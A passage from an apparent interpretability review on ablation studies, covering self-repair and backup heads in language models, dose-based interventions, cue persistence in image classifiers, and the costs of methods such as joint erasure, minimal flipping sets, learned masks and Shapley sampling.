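The effect is easiest to isolate in Pythia-160M, where attention and feed-forward sublayers run in parallel, so only the normalisation step follows the last layer's heads. For one of those heads, replacing its output with its output from another text shrank the normalisation scale on 91 per cent of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the average shrank the scale on 99 per cent, and zeroing it did so on all of them. Zeroing can therefore make a helpful head look harmful, because the smaller scale boosts everything else, and this boost may outweigh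 the loss of the head's output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism contributes roughly 30 per cent, but they describe the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They suggest freezing the scale during a removal, which eliminates this part of the response.

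Gong and colleagues found that, with the scale frozen, GPT-2's known backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, while the growth of other heads largely disappeared. In that task, then, the backup heads really do respond to the missing name movers.

### Does anything switch on?

Later components can respond to a head's removal without any dormant component becoming active. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit of the answer and a later neuron, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the 0.7 as self-repair, although no component has replaced the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In one Llama-7B experiment, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer offset at least a tenth of a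 head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. Deleting a component gives only one data point, which isn't enough to distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion, so they varied the size of the intervention. Four language models judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal separating true from false. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its partner, and measured how much later components contributed at each step.

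If a later component switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, whereas a component that had opposed the core neurons all along should produce a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 changed reliably with the dose, 52 of them against the core neurons and 16 with them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The change in normalisation scale explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response.

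The same approach gives another reason to distrust zeroing. They put every replacement value v on a scale:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (value on the partner statement − value on this statement)

A dose of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

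The evidence is good for this task, but it covers only one output token, and the researchers chose the later components because they promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their measurements fit the rival account reasonably well, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their response grew as more name movers were removed.

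On either account, the response depends on what the experimenter removes, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after these removals did not bring the known backups to the top. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from an image model with meaningless changes of the same size, and reports that compensation there also depended on the block's content.

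### Cues that outlast their location

Information can also become redundant during a single run, as it spreads from one position to others. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) traced this in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used photographs in which the classifier relied on a misleading cue, such as water behind a bird, and made a matching version of each without the cue.

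They ran the classifier on both versions. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal vectors at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, then let the original run continue. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that this undoes:

share undone = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score of the cue-free image)

A value of 1 means that replacing the vectors at that location works as well as removing the cue from the image. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and model, the share fell to a low level at some depth and stayed there for several layers. This low stretch began at a median depth of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network.

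The classifiers "keep using" a cue only in the sense that removing it late in the network, and only at its original location, fails to lower the score. Removing it from the photograph does lower the score, and Wang and Lu selected their cases for that reason. Some failure is inevitable in a vision transformer that classifies from a separate summary token, because that token has already collected information from the image and the experiment never replaces it. The replacement values came from a closely matched image, so strange inputs probably don't explain the result. As with relay tokens in language models, finding no effect at one place and depth does not establish that the model never used the cue.

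### Four remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to erase sets of components. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 removals, and every set of three takes 487,344, so an experimenter needs some way to choose. AtMan's joint suppression of similar image patches groups components by resemblance. Gong and colleagues start from a set that is already known to matter and ask which other components become more important without it:

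growth = effect of removing u after the known set is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

This method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared ones. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary single removals. No refinement of single removals could separate a useless head from a backup that is inactive in the intact model, because both score 0. However, someone must supply the first set, and the method is less accurate elsewhere. Across 12 tests on GPT-2's name task and on repeated text, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12.

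A second remedy is to search for the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision. When either of two words is enough for the decision, this search finds both, whereas removing one word at a time finds neither. It also helps with the texts in which Serrano and Smith could not flip a decision by removing the top item. When the classifier needs both words, however, removing either one flips the decision, so the search returns one of them arbitrarily. An exhaustive search is also feasible only for about ten words or fewer. For longer texts, Hase and colleagues allowed about 1,000 passes per explanation, but even then an approximate search can't guarantee finding the smallest set.

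The result of a completeness test can depend on how the heads to remove are chosen. Wang and colleagues tested whether their list of 26 heads was complete by removing the same heads from the full model and from a version reduced to those 26. If the list contained every head that mattered, the two should have responded similarly. They did when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups with the same function. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to widen the gap, found sets for which the two versions differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

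Learned masks, as in De Cao and colleagues (2020), replace the search with training. In the version Hase and colleagues tested, each word has an adjustable number that sets its chance of staying in the text. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the prediction while keeping few words. This avoids trying sets of words blindly, but on SNLI it reached a comprehensiveness of only 53, compared with 87 for random search with a similar budget. A mask trained this way also keeps only one of two words when either is enough to preserve the output, so the other looks irrelevant.

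Finally, the experimenter can approximate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orders, with one run for each component added. For 144 heads, 1,000 orders take about 144,000 runs, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many. In the two-word cases, each order gives a word either 0 or 1, so 100 orders leave a standard error of 0.05 around the true value of 0.5. Most of the runs are also missing many components, and the model's behaviour may be least typical under those conditions.
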